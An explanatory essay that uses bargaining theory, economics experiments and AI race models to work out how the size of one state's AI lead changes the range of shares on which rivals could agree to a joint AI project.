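# How the size of a lead in AI changes the terms on which rivals could share a joint project

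## The leader, the laggard and the terms of a joint AI project

A joint AI project is a single programme to build advanced AI that several states fund, staff and govern together, dividing the results on agreed terms. Whether two rivals could agree on such terms depends a good deal on how far ahead one of them is. Suppose a state is eight months ahead in AI, and the state behind it offers to merge their programmes and split the results. The leader (the state that is ahead) will want more than half. The laggard (the state that is behind) may accept less than half, but below some share it would rather carry on alone. If the lead were two years, both the share the leader wants and the smallest share the laggard would accept would change.

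The reason to consider a joint project is that the alternative looks bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the rival may overtake, the competition may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the systems they are building. Loss of control would ruin the winner along with the loser, so both states have something to gain by not racing. But there is little political interest in sharing. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA on the two countries' September 2026 summit, notes that Donald Trump does not want to share the American lead, and the experts in it do not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. For now the question is more about bargaining than diplomacy. It is whether there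 is a period when the leader is unsure enough of winning, and the laggard close enough behind, that both would do better together.

### What the terms cover

The founders of a joint project would have to settle at least the following:

- output: what fraction of the profits, and of anything else the systems produce, goes to each state;
- votes: who decides when to train, release or shut down a system;
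- access: who may run the models, and on whose territory the computers stand;
- funding: who pays for chips, electricity and staff;
- restraint: what each member promises not to build outside the project.

One plan from a research group, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), fixes all of these, down to 52% of the votes for the United States. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any job a person can.)

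States can trade these items against each other, and a leader might well give up profits to keep votes. Combining the items into one number, the leader's share of the project's total value, simplifies the arithmetic but loses some information, because votes do not divide as smoothly as money. Going from 49% to 51% of the votes can matter more than gaining ten points below 49% or above 51%.

### Fallbacks and the zone of agreement

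The sale of a used van, with invented prices, shows how the limits on a bargain work. The seller has a firm offer of $4,000 from a dealer, and the buyer can get an equally good van across town for $5,000. These are their fallbacks, what each expects to get without an agreement. A fallback sets the worst terms a party will accept, so the seller refuses anything under $4,000 and the buyer refuses anything over $5,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away, and those prices form the zone of agreement. The width of the zone, $1,000, is also the total the two gain by making a deal, and the price determines how they divide it.

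Changing the fallbacks can narrow the zone or move it. If the dealer raises his offer to $4,600, the zone narrows to $400. If he raises it to $5,200, no price suits both parties and there is no sale. But if van prices go up all over town, so that the dealer offers $4,500 and the other van costs $5,500, the zone moves up and is still $1,000 wide. The buyer will pay more, but the sale is no harder to make.

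In a joint AI project, the two states bargain over shares instead of a price. The zone of agreement is all the terms that both states prefer to their fallbacks, and its width is the distance between the leader's smallest acceptable share and the largest share the laggard will concede. The fallback is a race to build a decisive system, meaning AI powerful enough to give its first owner a lasting advantage over the other state. The value of this race to the leader depends first of all on p, the probability that the leader wins it. The laggard's probability of winning is 1 − p. A longer lead therefore improves the leader's fallback and worsens the laggard's, so the zone should move in the leader's favour, though it is much less obvious that it should close.

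A change in how much there is to divide could close the bargaining zone. The gain from pooling is the extra expected value that a joint project creates over a race. Part of it may come from safety. The race risk, r, is the probability of a catastrophe that ruins both states if they race, and the project risk, j, is the same probability if they work jointly. If j is well below r, the project is worth more than the race even before the states bargain over shares. The joining cost, K, offsets this gain. It is what both states together lose by entering, such as secrecy and freedom of action. In the van sale, K would be a fee for transferring the title. A fee of $300 cuts the original $1,000 zone to $700, and a fee of $1,100 prevents the sale, even though both parties wanted it.

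### What "the gap" can mean

"The AI gap" may mean the distance between the two states, the chance that this distance decides who wins, or how sure each state is of both. These can vary separately, so one state may be far ahead even though its lead is unlikely to decide who wins.

Distance, or lead, is how far ahead the leader is in capability, measured in months of progress or in steps of knowledge. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Months are easy to understand, but they don't show how fast capability is growing. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four. If the doubling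 time fell to two months, the same lead would be a factor of sixteen.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper with a formal model of an AI race, Stafford and Trager (2022) instead measure the gap between two states as the difference in their stocks of discoveries. Discoveries come at random, so a laggard two discoveries behind can have a lucky run and overtake the leader.

The same lead is worth more when the race is likely to end soon. In Stafford and Trager's model, the race ends when one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that shifts the whole contest, and neither state knows how many discoveries away that is. Each new discovery by the leader has the same chance of being that breakthrough. Suppose the leader makes two more discoveries before the laggard makes any. If the chance is one in two each time, the probability that the leader has won is 75%. If it is one in ten, the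 probability is only 19%, and the laggard probably still has time to catch up. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call a race more decisive when small leads in performance produce larger probabilities of victory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, winning alone is worth less than the leader hopes, and losing is less harmful than the laggard fears. This changes what each state could expect without a joint project, even if the size of the lead stays the same.

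The size of a lead is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles and that assessments of them are imprecise, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another formal model, others can observe a firm's internal systems only after a lag, when the firm deploys them. If two firms' released models are eight months apart, their internal systems could therefore be four months apart or twelve.

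This uncertainty takes two forms. Under shared ignorance, the states don't know who would win but agree on the odds, such as a 60% chance for the leader. Under conflicting optimism, their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%. If the leader puts its chance at 80% and the laggard puts its own at 40%, they are trying to divide 120% of a prize. The van seller would be in a similar position if he had never asked the dealer for a price but felt sure of getting $5,500. He would turn down the buyer's $5,000, even though the dealer's real offer of $4,000 would have left room for a sale.

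### Three kinds of deal

The deals that researchers have proposed or modelled differ in what happens to the lead once the states sign.

In a joint AI project proper, both states keep building AI, but within one programme. They divide the results, and the leader gets a larger share because of its lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says such a project could help developers who now treat each other as competitors strike a better balance between advancing AI and making it safe. It also says the project would need a degree of coordination between states that may have no precedent, and that if it succeeded it could become powerful relative to any single member. For a state used to acting alone, that power is itself a reason not to join.

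Trading technology for restraint works differently because the final prize is not divided. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard stops its own research towards the decisive system, and the leader shares its less advanced discoveries as it advances. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear weapons states share civilian nuclear technology with states that promise not to seek the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA of their title, helps with this sharing. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach the decisive system first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research.

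A joint pause stops the building altogether, so there is no output to share. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American technological lead. The leader could also have the most to gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two states, including a case in which a leader that breaks out of the pause gains a decisive result after 12 months of progress at full speed.

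The subject here is joint development. Pauses and bargains that trade technology for restraint are included for comparison, because the leader and the laggard weigh them against the same race. These categories overlap. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for ending their pause, and a joint project would need something like a pause on work outside it, or its members could race each other in secret.

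### Does a bigger lead help or hurt?

Two simple answers to this are in circulation, and they contradict each other.

One view is that a bigger lead makes deals easier because the laggard gives up. In what Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect, a state far enough behind has so little chance of winning that it will accept a bargain, and a state even further behind will drop out without one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* likewise mentions actors who learn that they are far behind and cede the prize. McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no effective agreement on AI safety is possible while China, eight months behind, believes it has a chance of catching up. In his view, tighter export controls could stretch the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, and Beijing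 would then think it worth negotiating for even modest limits on American AI.

According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States held the lead. A Treasury Secretary has an interest in saying so, and a protocol is a far smaller undertaking than a shared programme. McGuire argues more carefully, but he mostly explains why Beijing would negotiate. He gives little reason for Washington to keep negotiating once it is two years ahead, apart from a common interest in keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors.

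A bigger lead could instead make deals harder, because the leader doesn't need one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state will stay out of a treaty if its chance of winning the race is high enough, the prize large enough and the risk of doom low enough. A commentator whose analysis Fox News reported argued that the United States has little to gain from China and that China would use any deal to catch up.

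One reply, also in the 2025 paper on hardware guarantees, is that the laggard can offer concessions until the leader prefers to join. If shares are negotiable, a stronger leader should mean worse terms for the laggard but need not end the deal. This requires the laggard to have something to concede. A state so far behind that it would accept almost any share may have little to add to a joint project, and its promise to stop racing is worth little to the leader unless its racing could still cause a catastrophe for both.

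## How to calculate the range of acceptable shares

A simple model gives the two ends of the zone of agreement, which determine whether a laggard can always offer terms that a stronger leader would accept.

In the model, the prize is the decisive system, and its full value to its owner is set at 1. If the states race, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Each state cares only about its average outcome, so a 60% chance of the prize is worth 0.6 to it.

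The worked example sets the race risk r at 0.20, the project risk j at 0.05 and the joining cost K at 0.04, with each state bearing half of K. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three. A reader who thinks racing is half as dangerous can set r to 0.10 and follow the same steps.

### The two ends of the zone

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race, and the race has an 80% chance of not ending in catastrophe. Each side enjoys the prize only if it wins and there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the leader and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the laggard. These two fallbacks add up to 0.80, and the missing 0.20 is the race risk.

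A joint project avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95. If the leader's share is s, its expected payoff from the project is 0.95s, minus 0.02 for its half of the joining cost. The leader accepts if 0.95s − 0.02 is at least 0.64, its expected payoff from racing, so it needs a share of at least 69.5%. The laggard gets the rest and accepts if 0.95(1 − s) − 0.02 is at least 0.16, its own expected payoff from racing. It therefore needs at least 18.9%, which leaves at most 81.1% for the leader. Any leader's share between 69.5% and 81.1%, a range of 11.6 percentage points, makes both better off than racing.

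In symbols, the leader accepts a share s if

s(1 − j) − K/2 ≥ p(1 − r)

and the laggard accepts if

(1 − s)(1 − j) − K/2 ≥ (1 − p)(1 − r).

Solving each line for s gives the two ends of the zone:

leader's smallest share = [p(1 − r) + K/2] / (1 − j)

largest share the laggard concedes = 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − r) + K/2] / (1 − j)

The width is the second of these minus the first. The two fallbacks, p(1 − r) and (1 − p)(1 − r), add up to 1 − r, and the two halves of K add up to K, so

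width = 1 − [(1 − r) + K] / (1 − j) = (r − j − K) / (1 − j).

The odds of winning, p, cancel out. Any increase in the leader's chance of winning reduces the laggard's by the same amount, so their fallbacks always add up to the same total. A bigger lead therefore moves the zone in the leader's favour without narrowing it.

| Leader's odds of winning (p) | Leader's fallback | Laggard's fallback | Leader's smallest share | Largest share the laggard concedes | Width |
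|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 11.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 69.5% | 81.1% | 11.6 points |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 82.1% | 93.7% | 11.6 points |

Each extra percentage point in the leader's chance of winning raises both ends of the range by about 0.84 points. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would settle for an 82% share because the race ends in ruin one time in five, while the joint project fails one time in twenty.

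The two states together gain 0.11 from pooling at any odds, because the joint project is worth 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 to them and the race is worth 0.80. Dividing that gain equally gives the leader 50% of the project at even odds, 75% when its odds of winning are 80%, and 88% when they are 95%.

### What does change the width

The width of the zone is quite sensitive to the race risk, the project risk and the joining cost. The zone is only about one point wide if the race risk is 0.10 instead of 0.20, and about 22 points wide if it is 0.30. If the joining cost rose from 0.04 to 0.15, it would use up the whole gain, and no share would suit both states however close the race was. Two governments that disagree about whether a joint project makes sense may therefore disagree more about the danger of racing than about who is ahead.

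How the two sides split the joining cost, K, doesn't affect the width of the range. The leader might bear more than half of K because it has more secrets to lose. If it bears all of K, the range at 80% odds runs from 71.6% to 83.2%, which is two points higher than with an equal split and just as wide. The leader needs a larger share to make up for the added cost, and the laggard can accept a smaller one because it no longer bears half of K.

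Even if the range stays the same width, the two states can see the deal very differently. If the leader's odds are 95%, dividing the gain equally raises its prospects by about 7%, from 0.76 to 0.815, and more than doubles the laggard's, from 0.04 to 0.095. In the model, any improvement is enough for a state to sign, but a government might want more than 7% before accepting the political trouble of sharing a programme with a rival. K should include that trouble, and if the trouble grows with the lead, K is no longer constant.

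### Fearon's bargaining range

The reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war will bring losses. If they could agree on the outcome without fighting, both would avoid those losses. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

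Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and each state would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker. The stronger state should accept any share above 50%, and the weaker should agree to give it any share below 70%. The bargaining range therefore runs from 50% to 70%, and its width of 20 points equals the two states' combined losses from fighting. If the stronger state's probability of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70% to 90% and still be 20 points wide.

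In the AI model, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of the costs of war. If the joint project were free and safe, the width of the range of acceptable shares would equal r, the risk of catastrophe in a race. The leader loses more from this risk than the laggard does, because a catastrophe destroys a prize that the leader would probably have won. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and r is 0.2, the risk lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.16 and the laggard's by 0.04. On these assumptions, a leader that is more confident of winning has more to lose by racing.

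Even a strong leader may gain from a deal. Fearon makes a similar argument about war, that expecting the benefits to exceed the costs doesn't explain why states fight instead of settling. A war can look like a good gamble to one side, or even to both, and still be wasteful, because both would have been better off with the same result without the fighting. High odds of winning give the leader a reason to demand a large share, but they don't explain why the laggard doesn't offer it.

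The comparison with war is limited, however, because a joint AI project is expensive and carries its own risk of catastrophe. Fearon argues that scholars have wrongly assumed that rational states can face deadlock, in which no agreement is better for both than fighting, but his argument depends on a peaceful settlement costing nothing in itself. When j and K together exceed r, the width is negative and the states are deadlocked, even if both are perfectly rational and agree about everything. They might still do better with a cheaper arrangement, such as a pause.

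### Why bargaining can fail inside the range

Fearon gives three reasons why states may miss an agreement that both would prefer. One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. States know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that their rivals don't, and they can get better terms by exaggerating. In the worked example, a leader whose true odds are 80% could raise the laggard's limit from 81% to 94% by convincing the laggard that the odds are 95%. A sensible laggard will therefore distrust even true reports from the leader about its lead. Talking doesn't necessarily fix this, because a bluffing leader and an honest one would make the same claims.

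A commitment problem can also prevent an agreement. The agreement may be better for both states today, but if one of them will have a reason to break it later, the other won't sign. Fearon uses this to reinterpret preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it grows too strong. The rising power's growth alone doesn't explain the attack, because it could offer concessions now and in the future that would make the attack unnecessary. The declining power attacks because nobody can hold the rising power to its promises once it has risen.

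Fearon (1995) finds indivisible prizes a less convincing reason for bargaining to fail. His examples are abortion in domestic politics and the choice of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. States can usually get around the difficulty by paying compensation, linking the dispute to another one, or taking turns. In a joint AI project, only one state can have 51% of the votes, but the other could take a larger share of the profits, or the two could alternate holding the majority. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, because two states can draw lots for something they cannot split, but the loser may refuse to honour the result.

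Negotiators can still reach a deal when one of these obstacles exists. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States that bluff each other often reach agreement anyway. The paper compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A zone 11.6 points wide means only that a deal is available, and the formula doesn't give the probability that negotiators will reach it.

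### How people bargain with unequal fallbacks

By the same logic, unequal rivals should fight no more often than equal ones. The economist Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that the balance of power between states should affect who gets what, but not how likely war is. Political scientists have disagreed with him, some holding that war is most likely between states of similar strength and others that it is most likely between states of very different strength.

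Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested the prediction on 288 people from Munich universities. In each round, two players bargained over a prize of 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If they failed to agree, they had to fight for it in a contest where each player bought units of effort and had a chance of winning equal to his share of all the effort bought. The stronger player paid less per unit, 4 points against the weaker player's 5 in the nearly equal version and 2 against 7 in the unequal one. Both players knew the prices. If they cared only about points, the stronger player should have a 56% chance of winning the contest in the nearly equal version and a 78% chance in the unequal one.

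The researchers also varied how pairs bargained. For some pairs, the computer proposed a split, which both players had to accept or reject. It offered them 305 and 244 points in the nearly equal version and 427 and 122 in the unequal one, so that each player gained the same amount over what the contest should have been worth to him. In other pairs, both players proposed a figure at the same time, and they fought if the two figures added up to more than the prize. Each pair met for a single round, and the players changed partners and roles over 30 rounds.

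The share of pairs that ended up fighting was as follows:

| | Nearly equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Computer proposes the split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Players name their own figures | 26.9% | 53.2% |

When the computer proposed a split that matched the players' strengths, inequality made no significant difference to the rate of fighting, as Wittman and the AI model predict. The level of conflict is harder to reconcile with the theory, since every one of these pairs would have done better by accepting the split. When the players named their own figures, inequality doubled the rate of fighting.

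In the unequal version with a proposed split, the weaker players rejected the offer 32.9% of the time and the stronger players 8.6%. A weaker player who refused gave up 122 points for a contest that should have been worth about 27. Herbst and colleagues suggest that players cared about their relative standing, because fighting gave the weaker player his only chance of coming out ahead. Biologists call similar behavior in animals a "desperado effect". The refusals fell to about 20% in later rounds, so inexperience probably explains some of them. A state that is behind in AI does not get thirty rounds of practice, and its government might care about rank at least as much as a student does.

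The terms also had to match the players' relative strengths. In further sessions, the researchers swapped the splits designed for nearly equal and unequal players. Nearly equal players then faced the lopsided split of 427 and 122, and the weaker ones rejected it 61.8% of the time, although 122 was slightly more than the 108 points they could expect from the contest. Unequal players faced the milder split of 305 and 244, and the stronger ones rejected it 45.4% of the time, which made sense because they could expect about 332 from the contest. The model would have predicted the stronger players' refusals, but it doesn't account for those of the weaker players, who turned down an offer within the acceptable range.

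When nearly equal players named their own figures, two thirds of their demands were for half the prize, and 46% of pairs split it evenly. Fewer than 1% of unequal pairs did, and no other split became the obvious one to agree on. The unequal pairs that reached agreement gave the stronger player 312 points on average and the weaker 178, leaving about a tenth of the prize unclaimed. Stronger players who went to the contest earned 318.5 on average, so the stronger side typically gained nothing by agreeing. When the researchers displayed a suggested split that players were free to ignore, the rate of conflict among unequal players fell only from 53.2% to 51.2%.

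Unlike the AI model, the experiment doesn't hold the width of the zone of agreement constant. Unequal players spend less on fighting, because the weaker one has little reason to buy much expensive effort. In theory, this shrinks the zone from 271 points for nearly equal players to 190 for unequal ones, so some of the extra conflict may come from the lower spending on fighting. This can't explain all of it, because the zone shrank just as much for pairs with a proposed split, and the unequal pairs among them did not fight significantly more often than the nearly equal ones. How the two sides arrive at an offer seems to matter a good deal. Among nearly equal players, the computer's proposals led to slightly more fighting than letting the players choose for themselves. If states behave anything like this, an outside mediator would be most useful when the lead is large.

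Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested how closely agreed shares follow the parties' fallbacks, using both simultaneous demands and free negotiation. Standard theory predicts that both parties gain the same amount over their fallbacks. If the total is 1 and the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, the first party should get ½(1 + d₁ − d₂). A party whose fallback improves by 10 points should get 5 points more, and another 5 if the other party's fallback also worsens by 10. The subjects knew both fallbacks, which the researchers drew at random, but their agreed shares moved only about half as far as the theory predicts. This held in early and late rounds and when the stakes changed moderately. Risk aversion could not explain the result, but a model in which people care about each other's payoffs could. Neither bargaining procedure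 looks much like diplomacy, where negotiators can exchange offers for months.

In the AI example, it would be a serious problem if the leader's share moved only half as much as predicted. When the leader's odds rise from 50% to 80%, an equal division of the gain should raise its share from 50% to 75%. If the share moves half as far, it reaches only 63%, and the leader won't accept less than 69.5%. The proposed deal would fall outside the range of acceptable shares even though the width of that range hasn't changed. This starts to happen once the leader's odds pass about 64%.

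Later work by the same economists makes this less worrying. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), subjects earned their fallbacks through a repetitive task, and about a quarter of the time one of them had a fallback worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have given that person less than their fallback. When such subjects could exchange offers freely within a time limit, the shares followed the fallbacks about as closely as theory predicts. The shares still followed the fallbacks less closely than theory predicts when subjects made simultaneous demands or when fallbacks were below half. Anbarci and Feltovich describe the equal split as a "security blanket", and people seem to abandon it when it is plainly a bad deal for one of them.

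In the AI example, the leader reaches that position when its odds are about 57%. Above that, an equal split is worse for it than racing, so the pull towards half should fade as the lead grows, provided the two states can negotiate freely. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, however, people bargaining face to face often split the money equally even when one of them could have had about 80% of it without any agreement. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that the procedure was not anonymous and that the two parties had to sign a record sheet together. Diplomats also meet face to face and sign agreements, but they have to defend the result to a home government that has not felt the same social pressure.

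In these experiments, students played for small sums and knew both sides' strengths exactly. The results give some support to the idea that inequality alone need not prevent agreement. They also suggest that the weaker side is often the one to refuse, and that the two sides are more likely to miss a split both would accept when there is no obvious one to aim for.

### Where the result could break

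The odds cancelled out of the width because the model makes five assumptions, and real states could violate any of them.

The table uses the same race risk r in every row. If a leader that is far ahead can be more careful, r falls as p rises, which reduces the gain from pooling. The calculation also lets s take any value. If a treaty fixes the shares in advance, or a legislature will accept only certain terms, none of the available shares may fall within the acceptable range.

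The calculation also assumes that the two states agree on the odds. If their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, their fallbacks add up to more than 1 − r and the zone narrows. It also assumes that each state is indifferent to gambles, valuing a 60% chance of the prize as much as a certain 60% of it. A state that dislikes gambles would accept less than 60% to avoid the race. How much less depends on how uncertain the race is, so the width of the zone would then depend on p.

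Finally, the model assumed that each state later receives the share it agreed to. But a leader that expects to be further ahead next year can wait and ask for more, and a laggard that has shown the leader its best work has to trust that the leader will still give it the agreed share.

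## What pooling gains, and why the gain can shrink as the lead grows

In the worked example, the zone of agreement was 11.6 points wide whatever the leader's odds, because the race risk was fixed at 0.20. But a leader two years ahead has time to slow down and check its systems. If it does, racing becomes less dangerous, so a joint project would remove less risk.

### Where the gain comes from

In the formula, safety is the only source of gain. A real project could also avoid duplicate work and combine resources that only one of the two states has, such as chips, electricity, engineers or data.

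Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022) model a research joint venture between firms that are short of money. The partners cut duplicate projects and spend the savings on a wider variety of research, so they are more likely to make the discovery. But Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) point out in *Strategic Choice of Partners* that duplication can also help, because research is uncertain and many independent attempts can raise the chance that one succeeds.

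Two states with equally advanced AI will often be trying the same things at the same time. When one is two years behind, it is mostly working out what the leader already knows. Sharing would spare the laggard that work, but the leader would gain only the use of the laggard's freed engineers and chips. If the laggard would have dropped out anyway, there would be no duplicated work to save.

The value of chips, electricity and engineers depends less on the size of the gap than on its cause. Suppose a state is behind because it can't get enough chips, but has electricity to spare. Its electricity is as useful to a leader two years ahead as to one two months ahead. Its discoveries do lose value as the gap grows, because the leader has already made more of them.

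To include these gains, let v be the extra value the project gets from saved work and combined inputs, as a fraction of the prize. The gain from pooling is then

gain = (1 + v)(1 − j) − K − (1 − r),

which is the earlier r − j − K when v is zero. Each extra 1% of value adds about 0.0095 to the gain. It is hard to see v being large for a decisive system, since most of the value lies in having one at all, and building it more cheaply adds little. The worked example keeps v at zero unless stated.

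Combining computing power could also make the project faster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this speed against more bureaucracy, less innovation and a stronger response from China. The paper considers a merger of Western projects, but bureaucracy and lost innovation would also burden a project that included China. Extra speed is also not clearly a gain when haste is what makes AI dangerous. Unless the partners spent the extra computing power on safety, j could rise along with v.

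### How a lead can buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a lead affects the danger of a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

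A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the teams' "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, as the worked example assumes, losing is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ, the leader's safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

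Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, so the formula gives a safety level of 0.6. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works 60% of the time and the laggard gets 0.5 when it does, an average of 0.3. To overcome the lead and win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. Its AI would then work less than 30% of the time, so it gains nothing by trying. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an average of almost 0.4 instead of the 0.35 it would get by losing. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to cut safety and win.

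With e equal to 1, the race risk is 1 − Δ, where Δ is the lead. A lead of 0.80 gives a race risk of 0.20, and a lead of 0.94 gives 0.06. The lead is measured in units of the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a rival six months, a leader six months ahead could take every precaution and still finish first.

The model can't be used to estimate the leader's odds of winning, however. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, so p is 1 however small the lead is. Real states that lead also have doubts about their lead, so any pairing of p with r is a guess.

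Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with e equal to 1, each with a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows any capability, even its own;
- 33% if each team knows only its own;
- 42% if both capabilities are public.

The danger comes mostly from close races. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether they are in one, and on average cutting precautions gains them too little to be worth the risk. Once capabilities are public, some pairs discover that they are almost level and drop nearly all their precautions. If enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, public information can be safer than private information, but knowing nothing is still the safest. By this logic, proof that two states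 are level would raise the race risk and so the gain from pooling, though information also affects their chances of agreeing in other ways.

More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and nobody knows them, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge, and they also expect joint projects to reduce enmity. Forethought cautions that teams inside a single project might still race each other.

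Forethought agrees that a bigger American lead weakens the American incentive to race, but notes that a government that has concentrated its programme to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down, even with a longer lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason to doubt that a longer lead would bring more caution. It models two firms that can change speed at any time, where the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. In the more cautious of the model's two patterns of play, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, so a leader that pauses uses up its lead. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to race on, and a wide gap between the firms makes waiting for the follower less attractive. A state with a long lead would likewise have more to lose by stopping, even though it has more time to be careful.

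### When the race risk falls with the lead

If the leader does use its lead to be careful, the race risk in the worked example might fall from 0.20 when the two states are level to 0.12 when the leader's odds are 80% and 0.06 when they are 95%. These figures are illustrative, like the others. The project risk stays at 0.05 and the joining cost at 0.04.

| Leader's odds of winning (p) | Race risk (r) | Leader's fallback | Laggard's fallback | Leader's smallest share | Largest share the laggard concedes | Width |
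|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 11.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.704 | 0.176 | 76.2% | 79.4% | 3.2 points |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.893 | 0.047 | 96.1% | 92.9% | no zone |

At 95%, the leader wants at least 96.1% of the project and the laggard will concede at most 92.9%. Nothing the laggard could offer would close this gap, because the project is worth 0.91 to the two states together and the race is worth 0.94.

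A larger lead closes the zone only because it makes racing safer. The zone closes when the race risk r falls to j + K, which is 0.09 here. If r falls in a straight line between the last two rows, this happens when the leader's odds are about 87.5%.

Holding j at 0.05 may be too pessimistic, since a leader with time to be careful would bring the same care to a joint project. If the project risk is always a quarter of the race risk, as it is in the first row, j falls to 0.03 in the second row and 0.015 in the third. The zone is then 5.2 points wide at 80% odds but only half a point wide at 95%, where the joining cost uses up almost all the gain. If K also grows with the lead, the zone closes sooner. Combined inputs would widen it. Even with j back at 0.05, a v of a little over 3% would reopen the zone at 95% odds.

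### Races between equals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the probability of doom if AGI arrives rises. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the environments the paper considers, but not all.

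*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and acting together. In its model, three identical labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of winning the commercial prize. Under a common rule, all three labs spend the same share of their computing power on making AI more capable, and that share is chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

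| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition in the model so that three labs would choose that speed. The model is more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating how dangerous any of them would be.

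If we use Gan's risks for two labs (53% for the race and 6% for the common rule) and keep K at 0.04, the zone of agreement in the worked example is 46 points wide. But nearly all of this gain comes from going slowly. If the partners could wait at most 30 months in total, the risk under the common rule would be 47%, and the zone would shrink to about 4 points. A joint project that ran almost as fast as the racing labs would therefore gain its members little. A government that expects to lose the next election, or fears a third country, might not be willing to wait 69 months.

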